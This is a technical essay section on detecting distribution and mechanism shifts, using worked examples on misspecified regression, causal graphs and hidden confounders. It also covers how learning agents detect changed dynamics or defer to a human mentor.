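Researchers use invariance for two purposes that are easy to confuse. One is to build a predictor that keeps working when certain mechanisms change, and the other is to find out that a mechanism has changed. The two-feature example shows how different they are. Suppose an analyst fits two predictors in the baseline environment, one that uses X₁ alone and one that uses both features, and then leaves them fixed. Their mean squared errors are:

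| Predictor | Baseline | Noise in X₂ has variance 4 | Y = 2·X₁ + noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5·X₁ + 0.5·X₂ | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.75 |

The invariant predictor is unaffected when X₂ becomes noisier, but its error in the baseline is twice that of the other predictor. It is the better choice only if the variance of the noise in X₂ rises above 3. It does worse when Y's own equation changes, because the other predictor uses X₂, which is an effect of Y and so still reflects Y's new values. Invariance protects only against changes in mechanisms other than the label's. Whether predictors built on causes do better in practice depends on which changes occur in real data.

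The invariant predictor is useful for detection because it is insensitive to some shifts. Its error stays at 1 if X₂ becomes noisier or the distribution of X₁ changes, so a rise in that error points to Y's equation or to a hidden cause. The other predictor's error rises in both columns, so a rise alone does not distinguish a worse sensor from a new relation between X₁ and Y. But an analyst who keeps only the invariant predictor would not notice changes in X₂, such as a deteriorating sensor.

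An analyst who knows the graph can apply the same test to every variable, checking whether it depends on the environment given its direct causes. Any variable that does may have a changed mechanism. If the graph is unknown, the analyst can use Joint Causal Inference, which adds the environment to the graph as a variable and learns which mechanisms it affects. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) reviews this method.

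The two uses also need different data. An invariant predictor needs labels only from the training environments, and its users hope that the invariance extends to the next one. A detector also needs labels from the new environment. In the two-feature example, with the old slope on X₁ known to be 1, the standard error of a new slope estimated from n labelled cases is about 1/√n. A change from 1 to 2 is obvious within a few dozen cases, while a change from 1 to 1.1 reaches two standard errors only after about 400.

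## Telling a changed world from a wrong model

If a model is misspecified, its fitted slope can change even when the relation between X and Y stays the same, because the best fit depends on which inputs the data contain. An analyst who finds a new slope must therefore work out whether the relation has changed or the model was wrong all along. The old labels are out of date only in the first case. In the second, a better model fitted to them would work in both periods.

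### A straight line through a curve

Suppose that y = x² exactly, that x can only be 0, 1 or 2, and that an analyst fits a straight line by least squares. In the training data these values make up 45, 45 and 10 percent of cases. The slope of the best line is the covariance of x and y divided by the variance of x:

(1.25 − 0.65 × 0.85) / (0.85 − 0.65²) = 1.63

In later data the shares are 10, 45 and 45 percent, and the slope becomes

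(4.05 − 1.35 × 2.25) / (2.25 − 1.35²) = 2.37

Only P(X) has changed, and y = x² throughout. The old line's mean squared error still rises from 0.19 to 0.49, and fitting a new line brings the error back to 0.19. An analyst who watched only the error would probably mistake this for concept shift.

The analyst can check this by reweighting the old data to match the new inputs. The weights p′(x)/p(x) are 0.22 for x = 0, 1 for x = 1 and 4.5 for x = 2. A line fitted to the reweighted data has a slope of 2.37, the same as in the new data. The reweighted data contain only old labels, so the rise from 1.63 to 2.37 comes from fitting a line to a curve, not from a change in the law.

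If the law had become y = x² + x, the new slope would be 3.37, and reweighting the old data would still give 2.37. The table adds two cases in which the straight line is the right model.

| Law | Slope in old data | Slope in reweighted old data | Slope in new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = 2x throughout | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| y = 2x becomes y = 3x | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| y = x² throughout | 1.63 | 2.37 | 2.37 |
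| y = x² becomes y = x² + x | 1.63 | 2.37 | 3.37 |

If reweighting changes the slope of the old data, the model is wrong. If the reweighted old slope differs from the new slope, P(Y|X) has changed. Both can be true at once, as in the last row. Only the second check requires new labels.

In this example, a slope of 3.37 is suspicious even before any reweighting. A least-squares slope is a weighted average of the slopes between pairs of points. If y = x², those slopes are 1 (between x = 0 and x = 1), 2 (between 0 and 2) and 3 (between 1 and 2), so no mix of these inputs can produce a slope above 3.

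Comparing fitted lines can also miss a change. If the law changed from y = x² to y = 2.37x − 0.95, the new data and the reweighted old data would give the same fitted line. Comparing the average y at each x would reveal the change, because the average at x = 0 would fall from 0 to −0.95. This comparison is better whenever many cases share the same inputs, but reweighting is useful when there are so many features that hardly any two cases match.

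### Well-specification as invariance to the inputs

*Models as Approximations, Part I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014) gives the general rule behind this example. When datasets share the same average of Y for each value of X, the slopes of a linear regression depend on the distribution of the inputs if and only if that average is a nonlinear function of X. Two studies with the same variables and the same model can therefore report different slopes without contradicting each other. A reader can easily see that the inputs differed when there is one feature, but with many features the cause is almost impossible to diagnose if the studies report only separate summaries of each feature.

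A narrow range of training inputs can hide a wrong model. If the training data contained only x = 0 and x = 1, the line y = x would fit them perfectly and fail only when x = 2 appeared.

Buja, Berk and colleagues (2016), in *Models as Approximations — Part II*, turn the rule into a definition. Let θ be any quantity that an analyst computes from the joint distribution, such as a slope. It is well-specified for a given P(Y|X) if

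θ(P(Y|X), P(X)) = θ(P(Y|X), P′(X))

for all input distributions P(X) and P′(X) that allow the analyst to compute it. The definition applies to one quantity at a time. A slope is well-specified if the average of Y is linear in X, even if the noise is larger for some inputs than for others. The average noise variance is well-specified only if the noise is equally large everywhere. An analyst who cares only about the slope can therefore ignore uneven noise when checking for this kind of error.

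In 1980, the econometrician Halbert White proposed a reweighting test for linear regression. The analyst reweights one dataset in two ways, based only on the inputs, and tests whether the two resulting estimates differ by more than chance would explain. The test needs labels from only one environment, so a team can run it before deploying a model.

Buja and colleagues turn the idea into a diagnostic plot. They reweight the data nine times, each time favouring cases near a different decile of one feature, and plot that feature's coefficient. They applied this to counts of homeless people in 505 Los Angeles census tracts. The coefficient for the percentage of minority residents was negative where that percentage was low and positive where it was high. A later sample with more high-minority tracts could therefore reverse the sign of the fitted coefficient without any change in P(Y|X). A coefficient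 that varies across the reweightings by more than chance is misspecified, but one that stays constant could still vary under weights the analyst did not try.

Misspecification also makes chance differences harder to judge. If the true relation is curved, the fitted line varies from sample to sample because the inputs do, even without noise. The textbook standard error ignores this variation. In the Los Angeles data, the textbook standard error for the coefficient on vacant property was 0.90, while an estimate that allows for misspecification was 1.36. A comparison of two periods using the textbook figure would raise false alarms about 20 percent of the time instead of the intended 5 percent. For median income, the textbook figure was too large, which would make real changes harder to detect.

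Monitors that use labels can also confuse the two explanations. *Bootstrapped Control Limits for Score-Based Concept Drift Control Charts* (Wu and Apley, 2026) studies a monitor that tracks the average gradient of the model's log-likelihood on new labelled cases. For a straight-line model, this amounts to tracking the average residual and the average of the residual times x, which are both zero in the training data. Wu and Apley argue that the monitor still works when the model is misspecified, because a change in P(Y|X) usually changes the best-fitting parameters. This is a good reason to expect the monitor to detect such changes, but a change in P(X) can also set it off. In the y = x² example, the two averages rise to 0.26 and 0.66 under the new inputs, although P(Y|X) is the same. If the model were correct, the residuals would average zero at every x, so new inputs alone could not change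 the averages.

### Inputs that do not overlap

Reweighting works only where the old data contain cases to reweight. If x = 3 appears for the first time, its old frequency is zero and the weight p′(3)/p(3) is undefined. The formulas y = x² and y = x² + x(x − 1)(x − 2) agree at 0, 1 and 2, but at x = 3 they give 9 and 15. If a new case has x = 3 and y = 15, the law may have changed from x² to the longer formula, or the longer formula may have been true from the start, and old data from x = 0, 1 and 2 fit both accounts perfectly.

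*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* explains why more old data would not help. A distribution determines P(Y|X) only for inputs that can occur under it. For other inputs, P(Y|X) can take any value without changing the joint distribution. The usual measure of concept shift averages the difference between the old and new P(Y|X) over the new inputs, so it can take arbitrary values when some of those inputs could not occur under the old distribution. A structural equation may still have a definite value at x = 3, but the training distribution does not determine it.

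The replacement measure in the same paper uses optimal transport, which pairs old inputs with new ones by moving the old input distribution onto the new one with as little movement as possible. The paired inputs are mostly close together, and a small penalty term makes the pairing unique. The measure is the average distance between the label distributions of the paired inputs, and the paper uses it to bound a model's error on new data. However, because it compares labels at different inputs, a large value can mean either that the law changed or that it is steep. For example, if all old cases have x = 2, all new ones have x = 3 and y = x² throughout, the measure equals 9 − 4 = 5.

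Thin overlap causes a milder problem by reducing the effective sample size. In the example with y = x², each case at x = 2 counts 4.5 times, and by the usual formula, 1,000 reweighted cases are equivalent to about 400 ordinary ones. If only 1 percent of the old cases had x = 2, and the rest were divided evenly between 0 and 1, the 1,000 reweighted cases would be equivalent to about 50.

### Independences that no mechanism change can break

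A causal graph can also be wrong, and some of its errors show up as broken independences. In the health survey described earlier, age A affects infection Y, and infection causes fever F. The graph has no other arrows, so

P(F|A, Y) = P(A) P(Y|A) P(F|Y) / [P(A) P(Y|A)] = P(F|Y)

Among infected people, fever should therefore be equally common at every age. This holds whatever the three mechanisms are, so a vaccine, an ageing population or a mutation in the virus would not change it. If 90 percent of infected old people in one town have a fever, but only 60 percent of infected young people do, no change to a mechanism in this graph could produce that difference. There may be a missing arrow from age to fever, a hidden cause of both infection and fever, or selection in who took part in the survey.

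Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf (2022) state in *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* that the conditional independences implied by a graph hold in every environment that differs only in its mechanisms. If one of these independences fails in the training data, the graph was wrong from the start. If it held in a large training sample and fails later, an arrow or a hidden influence has probably appeared, which is the structural drift that Barboza and colleagues describe.

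The test has to use one environment at a time, because pooling can break an independence that holds in each. Suppose that, at every age, 60 percent of infected people have a fever in one year and 90 percent in the next. Old people make up 20 percent of the infected in the first year and 80 percent in the second, and both years have the same number of infections. In the pooled data, 84 percent of infected old people have a fever, compared with 66 percent of the young. This difference appears even though the graph is right, because two of its mechanisms changed between the years.

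Testing the independences that a causal graph implies misses many errors. If the correct graph runs from age to infection to fever, a graph with both arrows reversed implies the same independence. A graph with an arrow between every pair of variables implies no independences, so this test can never reject it. The simplest example is two variables connected by an arrow, though data from several environments can help reveal the arrow's direction.

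### One change that looks like several

Suppose X₁ causes X₂. Perry and colleagues prove, assuming faithfulness, that if either P(X₁) or P(X₂|X₁) changes, then both P(X₂) and P(X₁|X₂) change. An analyst who reverses the causal direction will therefore find two changes where only one took place.

For example, three hospitals use a test that is positive for 90 percent of patients who have a disease. Hospital A has a prevalence of 20 percent and a false positive rate of 20 percent. Hospital B differs from A only in its prevalence, which is 50 percent, and hospital C differs from A only in its false positive rate, which is 40 percent. The table shows how many conditional distributions differ between each pair of hospitals.

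| Hospitals compared | Arrow from disease to test | Arrow from test to disease |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 2 |
| A and C | 1 | 2 |
| B and C | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 6 |

Perry and colleagues call this total the mechanism shift score. They prove that no graph over the same variables scores lower than the true one, though others may tie with it, as the comparison between B and C shows. When every mechanism changes, every graph has the maximum score, so the method depends on the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis.

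They also bound how many environments are enough. Suppose that each mechanism differs between any two environments with probability ρ, that there are n environments, with n even, and that M graphs imply the same independences. The true graph then has the lowest score on its own with a probability of at least

1 − M [1 − ρ(1 − ρ)]^(n/2)

For two candidate graphs and a probability of 95 percent, the bound is 26 environments if ρ is 0.5. It rises to 80 if ρ is 0.1 or 0.9, because very rare or very common changes carry less information. The bound is conservative, since it uses only n/2 of the possible pairs.

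Perry and colleagues tested the score on real measurements of 11 cellular proteins under nine experimental conditions. They started from the correct undirected connections and used the score to choose the directions. Most of the directions matched the accepted network, and the exceptions involved proteins whose connections researchers disagree about or suspect of forming loops. This result supports the method but shows less about natural shifts, because experimenters created the conditions.

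A misspecified test can give the wrong number of changed mechanisms. In simulations with nonlinear mechanisms, a test designed for linear relations did noticeably worse than flexible ones. The example with y = x² shows a likely reason. If P(X) changes and the analyst compares straight-line fits, P(Y|X) appears to have changed too, so one change again looks like two. *iSCAN* (Chen, Bello and colleagues, 2023) locates changed mechanisms from the shape of the pooled distribution, without having to choose a whole graph. It still assumes nonlinear mechanisms with additive noise and no hidden common causes.

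Selection can make the wrong graph look better than the right one. In the earlier example of clinics that refer patients because they tested positive, an analyst who wrongly draws the arrow from test to disease finds one change, while one who correctly draws it from disease to test finds two. The proof does not cover this case, because referral depends on a variable in the graph and does not change any mechanism in it.

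### Mechanisms that change together

Mechanisms that repeatedly change together may share a hidden cause. Karlsson and Krijthe (2025) use this to look for hidden common causes of a treatment and its outcome in *Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms*.

Suppose that sicker patients get higher doses and stay in hospital longer, and that nobody records severity:

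dose = a + severity + noise

stay = b × dose + severity + noise

Here a is the hospital's general policy on doses. Let severity have mean m, and let severity and the noise in the dose both be Gaussian with variance 1. The average dose is a + m, and a line fitted to predict length of stay from dose has intercept (m − a)/2. If a hospital raises a by 2, its average dose rises by 2 and the intercept falls by 1, although the equation for the stay has not changed. The intercept falls because a patient on a given dose is likely to be less ill in a hospital that prescribes higher doses to everyone. Without the hidden effect of severity, the intercept would not depend on a.

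Karlsson and Krijthe fit a treatment model and an outcome model in each environment and measure how strongly the two models' coefficients vary together across environments. They then shuffle the treatment coefficients among environments to see how much they would vary together by chance, resampling the data to account for estimation error. The method works only if the treatment policy or the distribution of the hidden cause differs between environments.

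An older approach checks whether the outcome depends on the environment once the analyst accounts for treatment and recorded features. It treats any dependence as a sign of a wrong model, so it also raises an alarm when the outcome mechanism has changed. Karlsson and Krijthe's test allows the outcome mechanism to change, as long as it changes independently of the treatment mechanism. They compared the methods on simulated treatments and outcomes for real twin births, with US states as the environments. Their test found hidden common causes more often than the older approach, and its false alarm rate stayed below 5 percent when all the common causes were recorded.

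The test can still miss a hidden cause. In the hospital example, a difference in policy moves the average dose and the intercept in opposite directions, while a difference in severity moves them in the same direction. If a and m vary independently and by the same amount across hospitals, the two effects cancel and the covariance is zero. If a and m are also Gaussian, the coefficients are completely independent. (The paper's theorem says that a hidden common cause always makes the coefficients dependent if at least one of these parameters varies, which overlooks this case.)

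The test can also falsely indicate a hidden cause when the model is wrong. When Karlsson and Krijthe fitted straight lines to data from a quadratic process with no hidden cause, false alarms became too frequent. Quadratic or more flexible models brought the false alarm rate back below 5 percent, but the test became less able to detect real hidden causes as flexibility increased.

Joint changes can also come from selection. Suppose half the people in a town smoke, and 60 percent of smokers and 20 percent of non-smokers have a cough. A medical register that used to include everyone now includes all people with a cough but only a quarter of the others. In the register, the share of smokers rises from 50 to 64 percent. Coughs rise from 60 to 86 percent among smokers and from 20 to 50 percent among non-smokers. The mechanisms for smoking and coughing both appear to have changed, although nobody's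 habits or health have changed.

*Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* uses such patterns to distinguish selection from hidden causes. A change in a hidden cause affects the apparent mechanisms of its direct effects, but not those of variables further upstream. A change in selection affects the apparent mechanisms of the variables that determine selection and of everything upstream of them, as in the register, where it affected smoking through coughing.

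For each variable, the method groups the environments in which that variable's mechanism appears to be the same, then compares the groupings across variables to find joint shifts. An earlier method by Mameche and colleagues does this too. The newer one adds ancestral coverage, which is the number of variables that shift together divided by the total number of those variables and all their causes. Selection gives a coverage of 1, and hidden causes usually give less. The implementation diagnoses selection when coverage is 0.6 or above.

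That threshold can fail in small graphs. If a recorded variable W causes both X and Y, and a hidden variable also affects X and Y, a change in the hidden variable shifts X and Y but not W. The coverage is 2/3, so the method would wrongly diagnose selection. This error is less likely in large random graphs, because the effects of a hidden cause tend to have many other causes. The method did well on synthetic data and gave the right diagnosis in a case study of cell signalling, but its main theorem covers only one hidden variable at a time.

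All these methods depend on the independent mechanisms assumption. A joint change can also mean that this assumption is false, as with the bank that tightened its lending rule because riskier customers had begun to apply. Karlsson and Krijthe therefore describe their method as a joint test of two assumptions, that mechanisms are independent and that there are no hidden common causes. To tell which assumption failed, an analyst needs to know how the environments came to differ.

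### The objection that real shifts are dense

The sparse mechanism shift hypothesis may not describe most real shifts. *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts* (Jeong and Rothenhäusler, 2024) argues that many real shifts arise from numerous small, random changes that affect every part of a distribution. For example, teams that replicate a study with the same protocol still differ in many minor ways.

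Their model divides the possible outcomes into many small bins and multiplies the probability of each bin by a random factor. Every average then shifts by a random amount that is approximately Gaussian. For a group G that makes up a share P(G) of the population, the typical change in the average of Y is

s × √(Var(Y|G) / P(G))

where s is the overall strength of the shift. If Y is equally variable in all groups, the average in a group that makes up 1 percent of the population moves about ten times as much as the average in the whole population. There may be no invariant conditional distribution for a predictor to rely on. With enough data, the test used in invariant causal prediction would reject every subset of features, and every graph would have the maximum mechanism shift score.

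Jeong and Rothenhäusler found support for their model in gene expression data from 44 human tissues. They compared the covariances of 1,000 random pairs of genes across tissues. In some pairs of tissues, the covariances followed a clear linear relation, as the model predicts when two distributions have similar random shifts. Differences from one reference tissue were also approximately Gaussian. The data show that changes in the observed statistics were widespread, but they don't show how many mechanisms changed, because a single upstream change, such as a different mix of cell types, could alter the covariances of thousands of gene pairs.

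Another experiment used Californian data to predict incomes in other US states, then added data from Puerto Rico. When the target was Washington, the extra data increased the error, even with importance weights that correct for covariate shift. A different method gave all data from one place the same weight, chosen so that the combined mix of occupations matched Washington's as closely as possible. This avoided the problem because it gave the Puerto Rican data almost no weight. The result suggests that P(Y|X) differed between the places, but a change in a single mechanism, such as pay within each occupation, could also explain that difference.

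*Learning under random distributional shifts* (2023) applies a similar model to the placement of asylum seekers in the Netherlands and to an early childhood programme in the United States. In both cases, combining standard prediction with a proxy for the long-term outcome predicted that outcome substantially better than either did alone. Assuming random shifts therefore helped prediction, but this is weaker evidence that the shifts arose randomly.

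Perry and colleagues acknowledge that sparsity is hard to verify, but suggest it may be sufficient that only a few changes are large enough to detect. In *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains*, Garg, Stettler and colleagues (2026) build this idea into a model of survey data from different countries and US regions by ruling out interventions that barely alter a mechanism.

This reply makes sparsity depend on the sample size. When the old rate is known and near one half, a change of 0.1 reaches two standard errors with 100 cases, and a change of 0.01 does so with 10,000. A dataset of 1,000 cases might therefore show one large change and miss twenty small ones, while a dataset of a million would show them all. For the reply to hold at every sample size, a few changes must be much larger than the rest. An analyst can check this by estimating the size of each mechanism's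 change instead of counting how many pass a significance test. If the sizes form a bell curve with no outliers, the dense account fits better.

### What no test can find

If two models predict the same distribution in every available environment, no test on those environments can distinguish them, however much data an analyst collects. For example, the formulas x² and x² + x(x − 1)(x − 2) agree when x is 0, 1 or 2 and differ at every other value. A changed equation and a shifting hidden cause can also produce identical data, as in the earlier example of invariant prediction with a hidden variable. New environments or experiments may separate such models, but only if the models make different predictions about them. A Bayesian agent has a related problem when all its hypotheses are false, because comparing them with each other cannot show that none is true.

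Flexible models can hide errors by fitting too much. A quadratic curve can pass through any three averages at x = 0, 1 and 2, so reweighting those inputs never changes the fit, and any later difference on them correctly indicates a change in the law. But if the curve can also depend on the date, the model can fit y = x² in the first year and y = x² + x in the second as a single unchanging rule. A graph with arrows between every pair of variables and from the environment to each variable is just as flexible, because it allows any distribution in any environment.

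Such a model can describe what happened in each period, but no data from those periods could count against it. To make it testable, the analyst has to restrict it in advance, for example by holding some mechanisms fixed across environments or limiting how quickly mechanisms can change. The result of the test then depends on whether that restriction is true. If the analyst wrongly assumes that a mechanism cannot change within a year, a real change in June will look like a fault in the model.

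## What an agent can check for itself

A robot or a trading program acts as well as predicts. Its actions affect which data it receives, so it can gather evidence that a monitor watching a fixed stream of cases never gets. It also receives some labels automatically.

### Labels that arrive and labels that do not

A world model estimates P(s′|s, a), the probability of each next state s′ given the current state s and an action a. Here s and a are the features and s′ is the label, so an agent that observes the next state gets a true label at every step. If a robot's left wheel starts to slip, the robot ends up somewhere other than its model predicted and can measure the error immediately, whereas a lender waits a year or more to learn whether its prediction about a loan was right.

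The agent gets these labels only for the actions it takes. Suppose a delivery robot takes a lift on one trip in 50, and the lift's failure rate rises from 10 to 30 percent. The difference reaches two standard errors after about nine rides, which take about 450 trips.

Reinforcement learning usually assumes that the agent also receives a reward after each action, a number that scores the result. In many tasks, a person has to supply that number. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) separates the reward that defines a task from the reward that the agent observes. If a human supervisor leaves, the agent stops seeing rewards, but the task stays the same. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) studies agents that can obtain the missing reward, for example by asking for it or by pushing a button that turns on monitoring but carries a penalty. Unobserved rewards differ from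 sparse rewards, which the agent sees at every step but which are mostly zero.

An unobserved reward can change without leaving any trace. Suppose an employer starts to prefer a different filing system but does not tell the software agent that files the documents. The probability of any history of actions a and observations o is

π(a₁) P(o₁|a₁) × π(a₂|h₁) P(o₂|h₁, a₂) × …

where π is the agent's policy and hₜ is the history up to step t. The reward appears nowhere in this product, so every history is exactly as likely as before. The limit on label-free monitors therefore also applies to agents that experiment. No choice of actions can reveal the new preference unless one of them produces an observation that depends on it, such as the answer to a question.

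### What an experiment adds

When the outcome is observable, acting can distinguish between explanations that fit passive data equally well. The earlier example had two such explanations, a changed equation and a shifting hidden cause. Let X₁ be the water that greenhouse staff give the plants, Y the plants' growth and H the sunlight, which nobody records. The slope of growth on water rises from 1 to 2. The plants may now respond twice as strongly to water. Or the response may have been 1.5 all along, but the staff used to water less on sunny days and now water more on those days.

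An agent that controls the taps can choose the amounts of water at random, which removes any link between water and sunlight. The slope will then be 2 under the first explanation and 1.5 under the second. With the same spread of amounts as before, about 20 trials are enough for the two slopes to differ by two standard errors. If the amounts vary three times as widely, about three trials are enough.

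*Quickest Causal Change Point Detection by Adaptive Intervention* (2025) generalises this to linear systems. When the strength of one arrow changes, setting the variable at its start concentrates the change in the variable at its end, and a more extreme setting produces a larger shift. The agent usually doesn't know which arrow changed, so the paper proposes a rule for choosing the values that ensures the best variable to set is always the one at the start of the changed arrow.

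Control engineers make a similar distinction. *Robust Fault Diagnosis by Optimal Input Design for Self-sensing Systems* (2017) contrasts passive diagnosis, which uses data from routine operation, with active diagnosis, which adds a test signal. Engineers typically require this signal to disturb the system's useful output as little as possible, which limits how extreme the settings can be.

*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) points out that an agent sometimes can't tell which shift occurred even when it knows both the old and the new distribution. Suppose a gate is open at random half the time. Reversing its state and redrawing it with a coin toss both leave it open half the time. The difference matters if the agent has to predict what the same shift would do elsewhere. For example, a gate that was open 90 percent of the time would be open 10 percent of the time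 after a reversal and 50 percent after a redraw.

### Robust agents and causal models

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that does well under enough different shifts must have learned a causal model. In their setting, the agent observes some variables and makes a decision. Its utility depends on the decision and the environment, but the decision does not affect the environment. The shifts are local interventions, which replace a variable's value v with f(v) for some function f, and random mixtures of these.

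Their first theorem concerns an agent that makes the best decision under every such shift. For almost all tasks in which the best decision depends on the environment, the agent's policies determine the causal graph and the joint distribution of all the variables that influence its utility. "Almost all" excludes finely tuned cases, such as one where a variable changes the spread of the utility but not its average. Their second theorem allows the agent a regret of up to δ, where regret is the utility lost compared with the best decision. The policies then determine an approximate causal model, whose error grows in proportion to δ when δ is small.

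An agent's decisions can reveal its model. Suppose an agent bets on whether a seed will sprout and earns 1 if it is right. Left alone, 80 percent of seeds sprout. Someone kills a share q of the seeds and tells the agent q. The best bet switches when 0.8(1 − q) = 0.5, which gives q = 0.375. An observer who sees only the bets can recover the sprouting rate as 0.5 / (1 − 0.375) = 0.8. If the agent may lose up to 0.02 by betting wrongly, it might switch slightly too early or too late, so the observer's estimate could fall anywhere from 0.784 to 0.816. Repeating the procedure with watering forced on and then forced off shows whether water affects sprouting, because the switching point moves only if it does.

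The agent in this example was told the shift, as is the agent in the theorem. Richens and Everitt write its policy as π(d|pa_D, σ), where d is the decision, pa_D is what the agent observes and σ is the shift. They say they study "known distributional shifts". Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have had a certain treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment and has to work out its consequences.

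The theorem therefore does not show that robust agents can detect shifts. Richens and Everitt note that it also covers agents that cope with unknown shifts, since such an agent could be given σ and ignore it. These agents must have a causal model, but they may still be unable to tell which shift has occurred. A third theorem shows that a causal model is sufficient for finding good policies, but it also assumes that the agent knows the intervention.

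For some shifts, no uninformed agent can do well. Suppose a shift reverses every outcome, so that 20 percent of seeds sprout instead of 80, and the agent sees nothing different before betting. It must then bet the same way with or without the shift. Always betting on sprouting is the best rule without the shift, but falls 0.6 short of the best rule with it. Tossing a coin falls 0.3 short in both cases, and no other rule has a smaller worst-case shortfall, even for an agent with a perfect causal model of the seeds.

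The agent also has to obtain the causal model, and labelled data from one environment are generally not enough to determine the direction of the model's arrows. Richens and Everitt note that unlabelled inputs from shifted environments can help in principle.

### General agents and world models

A later theorem covers agents whose actions do affect the environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue sequences of up to n subgoals. For every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. They prove that the agent's policy determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with

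|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a transition with probability 1/2 and a failure rate δ of 0.1, the error is at most 0.105 if n is 51 and 0.053 if n is 201. In the proof, the agent chooses between two incompatible goals, and we infer from its action which one is easier to achieve. If an agent optimises only the immediate result of its next action, we can't infer anything about the transition probabilities from its policy.

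We can learn even less about detecting change from this theorem, because it assumes that the agent observes the full state and that the transition probabilities never change. If they did change, the agent's policy would still encode the old probabilities until the agent learned again. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and to worlds they observe only in part. It also gives a limiting case in which every state produces the same observation. The best policy may then not depend on the transition probabilities, so nobody could recover them from it.

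Because general agents do not perform equally well on all tasks, *World Models in Pieces* (2026) gives guarantees for individual transitions. An agent that handles one part of its environment well may have a poor model of another. A large prediction error there could mean that the agent never learned the rule in the first place.

### When none of the hypotheses is true

A Bayesian agent gives each of its hypotheses a prior probability. It multiplies each prior by the probability that the hypothesis assigned to the data, then rescales the results to sum to 1, which gives the posterior. Because of the rescaling, the posterior doesn't show whether every hypothesis fitted the data badly.

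*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) illustrates the danger with two hypotheses, that an event has probability 0.2 and that it has probability 0.8. The true probability is 0.5, so both are equally wrong. Each success multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by 4, and each failure divides them by 4. If the odds start even and 55 of 100 trials succeed, they end at 4¹⁰, or about a million to one. Odds at least this extreme, in favour of either hypothesis, arise by chance more than a third of the time.

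*Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) shows that as data accumulate, the posterior becomes confined to a set of values that Berk called the asymptotic carrier. If the model is correct, this set contains only the true value. If the model is wrong, the set can contain several values, and the posterior may never settle on one. In the example, it keeps swinging between 0.2 and 0.8. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves for a much broader class of models that the posterior concentrates near the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. If the true probability were 0.55, the nearest hypothesis would be 0.8, and the agent would become increasingly certain of it.

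A shift can make all of an agent's hypotheses false, even if one of them was true before. Suppose an agent starts with a uniform prior over success rates from 0 to 1 and assumes that the rate is constant. It sees 90 successes in 100 trials, the rate changes, and it then sees 10 in 100. Its posterior now has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.035, so the agent is confident that the rate is near 0.5, although it never was. Adding hypotheses in which the rate changes once, at an unknown time, would fix this case. An agent can recognise a change in this way only if one of its hypotheses describes that change at least roughly.

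### Guarantees about asking for help

An agent that is unsure could ask a person. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, design a Bayesian agent that can hand over any decision to a mentor, such as a human or a policy known to be safe. The agent works as follows:

1. It collects its most probable world models until they make up more than a share β of the posterior, such as 95 percent.
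2. It finds the policy with the highest expected reward in the worst of these models.
3. It draws one world model and one model of the mentor from its posterior, and estimates how well the mentor would do.
4. It defers if this estimate exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case value is zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of deferring goes to zero. They also prove a safety result for events that have never happened before, including disasters that the designers cannot describe. The probability that the agent never causes a given event of this kind for the first time is at least

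1 − (1 − β) / (c_E w(μ))

where w(μ) is the prior probability of the true world μ, and c_E is a constant that depends on the event. If w(μ) is 0.01 and c_E is 0.1, then β has to be 0.99999 for a guarantee of 99 percent. With β at 0.95 the formula gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing.

These results assume that the true world is among the agent's hypotheses. A hypothesis may depend on the whole history, so the world can change, provided that one of the hypotheses describes the change. Cohen and Hutter argue that the assumption is harmless if the agent considers all computable world models. But nobody can carry out the calculations for such a large set, so a practical agent has to use a smaller one.

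If the agent's hypotheses don't include the truth, it can stop asking the mentor while it is still wrong. Suppose an action has a success rate of 0.55, the agent's only hypotheses are 0.2 and 0.8, and the mentor would choose another action with a success rate of 0.6. Once the odds favor 0.8 by a million to one, the set of probable models contains only 0.8, even with β at 0.99999. The worst case in that set is better than the mentor's 0.6, so even a pessimistic agent acts alone and does worse than the mentor from then on.

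*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces the Bayesian assumption with two others. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn, and what the mentor does in one situation must be nearly as good in similar ones. The agent never sees its payoffs, which are its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, and learns only from the mentor's answers. Under these assumptions, the agent's shortfall compared with the mentor and its rate of asking both go to zero. Without a learnable class, any algorithm whose rate of asking goes to zero can do arbitrarily badly in the worst case. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to environments where actions have permanent effects. The total shortfall may grow in these environments,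 but more slowly than the number of steps.

In the 2024 model the mentor's policy is fixed, so the same input always gets the same answer. If a new regulation changes the right answer for familiar inputs, an agent that no longer asks about them will not find out. An agent that asks about a random 1 percent of familiar cases would get its first changed answer after an average of 100 such cases. But if the rate of asking goes to zero as the agent becomes self-sufficient, the gaps between questions grow without limit, and so does the possible delay in noticing a change that only a person can reveal.

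### Detecting changed dynamics from prediction errors

An agent can notice that its current hypothesis fits badly without having a true one. If it hypothesizes a success rate of 0.8, it should expect about 80 successes in 100 trials, with a standard deviation of 4. A result of 55 is more than six standard deviations too low, regardless of how 0.8 compares with a rival hypothesis of 0.2. Several recent systems apply this kind of check to learned world models.

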